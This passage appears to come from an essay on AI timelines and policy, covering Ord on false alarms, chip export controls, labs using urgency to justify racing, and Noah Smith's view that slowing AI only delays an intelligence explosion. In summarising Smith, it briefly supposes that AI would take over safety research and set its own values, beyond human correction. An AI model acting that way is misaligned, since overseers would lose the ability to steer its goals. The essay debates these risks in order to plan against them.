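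False alarms also make later warnings less credible. Ord expects some people to dismiss the danger if the events of *AI 2027* haven't happened by the end of that year, even though the scenario was meant as an illustration. He therefore recommends giving a range of dates. Another forum commenter worries that a range means little to friends without a statistical background, and Ord admits that he doesn't yet know the best way to explain it.

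Premature rules can do more lasting damage. The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in 2022. Ord says the White House knew that this might push China to build its own chip industry, but was thinking mainly about early AI. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, China will have had thirteen years to catch up and may be ahead. The restrictions could therefore help if AI comes soon but do harm if it comes late. A law with an expiry date would limit the damage, though companies may not regain a lost market when the law expires.

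Urgency can also make AI more dangerous. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objects that Anthropic and others have used the argument that AI "could be coming soon" to justify building the most advanced systems themselves. If this brings superintelligence closer without making it safer, *q* is negative, and a higher probability of an early date makes the project worse.

Money and attention spent on superintelligence also can't go toward reducing the harm that AI does now, such as fraud or unfair automated decisions. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) is suspicious of the motives of technology "prophets" who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can protect humanity from it. That is a good reason to distrust what the companies say should be done, but it isn't evidence about when superintelligence will arrive.

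The threshold rule can account for neglected harms if *c* includes the value of the best alternative use of the money. If a dollar spent on present harms would do three dollars' worth of good, *c* is 3 instead of 1, and the threshold in the original example rises from 10 to 30 per cent. The real cost is lower for measures that reduce both present harms and those from superintelligence. Outside audits and better computer security, for example, are useful against today's criminals even if superintelligence never appears.

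### Noah Smith's objection

In November 2026 the economist Noah Smith argued in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that people were having the wrong discussion, because those who want to slow AI down spend their time arguing about one they can't prevent. Smith takes the risks of AI seriously, and two months earlier, in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026), he had called for making sceptics and China "properly scared".

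Smith argues in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that if an intelligence explosion is possible, AI will eventually reach the level that sets it off. Halving the pace of progress would delay the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't believe governments could manage one. He also doesn't think safety research could keep up once the explosion began. By then, the AI would be doing the research and would decide for itself what to value.

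He also doubts that an explosion would be more dangerous than what is already happening. He points out that nobody counts AI's recent leap in mathematics as an intelligence explosion. Even steady progress could have sudden effects. Studies of electrification and computerized machinery found that a technology does little for a particular use until it becomes worth adopting, and then quickly raises productivity there. An economy with many such thresholds could change abruptly while AI improved at a constant rate.

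Smith is too quick to dismiss a delay of two years. If Cotton-Barratt's assumption about difficulty holds and the amount of work each year stays the same, going from two years of work to four adds as much to the chance of success as going from twenty to forty. The delay is worthless only if nothing people do beforehand can affect how an intelligence explosion turns out. Smith gives reasons to think that earlier safety research can't affect it, but no reasons to think the same about limits on who controls the chips or agreements to share power, which people can put in place before an explosion starts.

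His doubt that an explosion would be any worse than steady progress is more useful to a planner. Estimates of feedback strength are still too rough to show whether an explosion is coming. But if steady progress is dangerous enough to require the same preparations, planners can start on them before anyone has measured the feedback properly.
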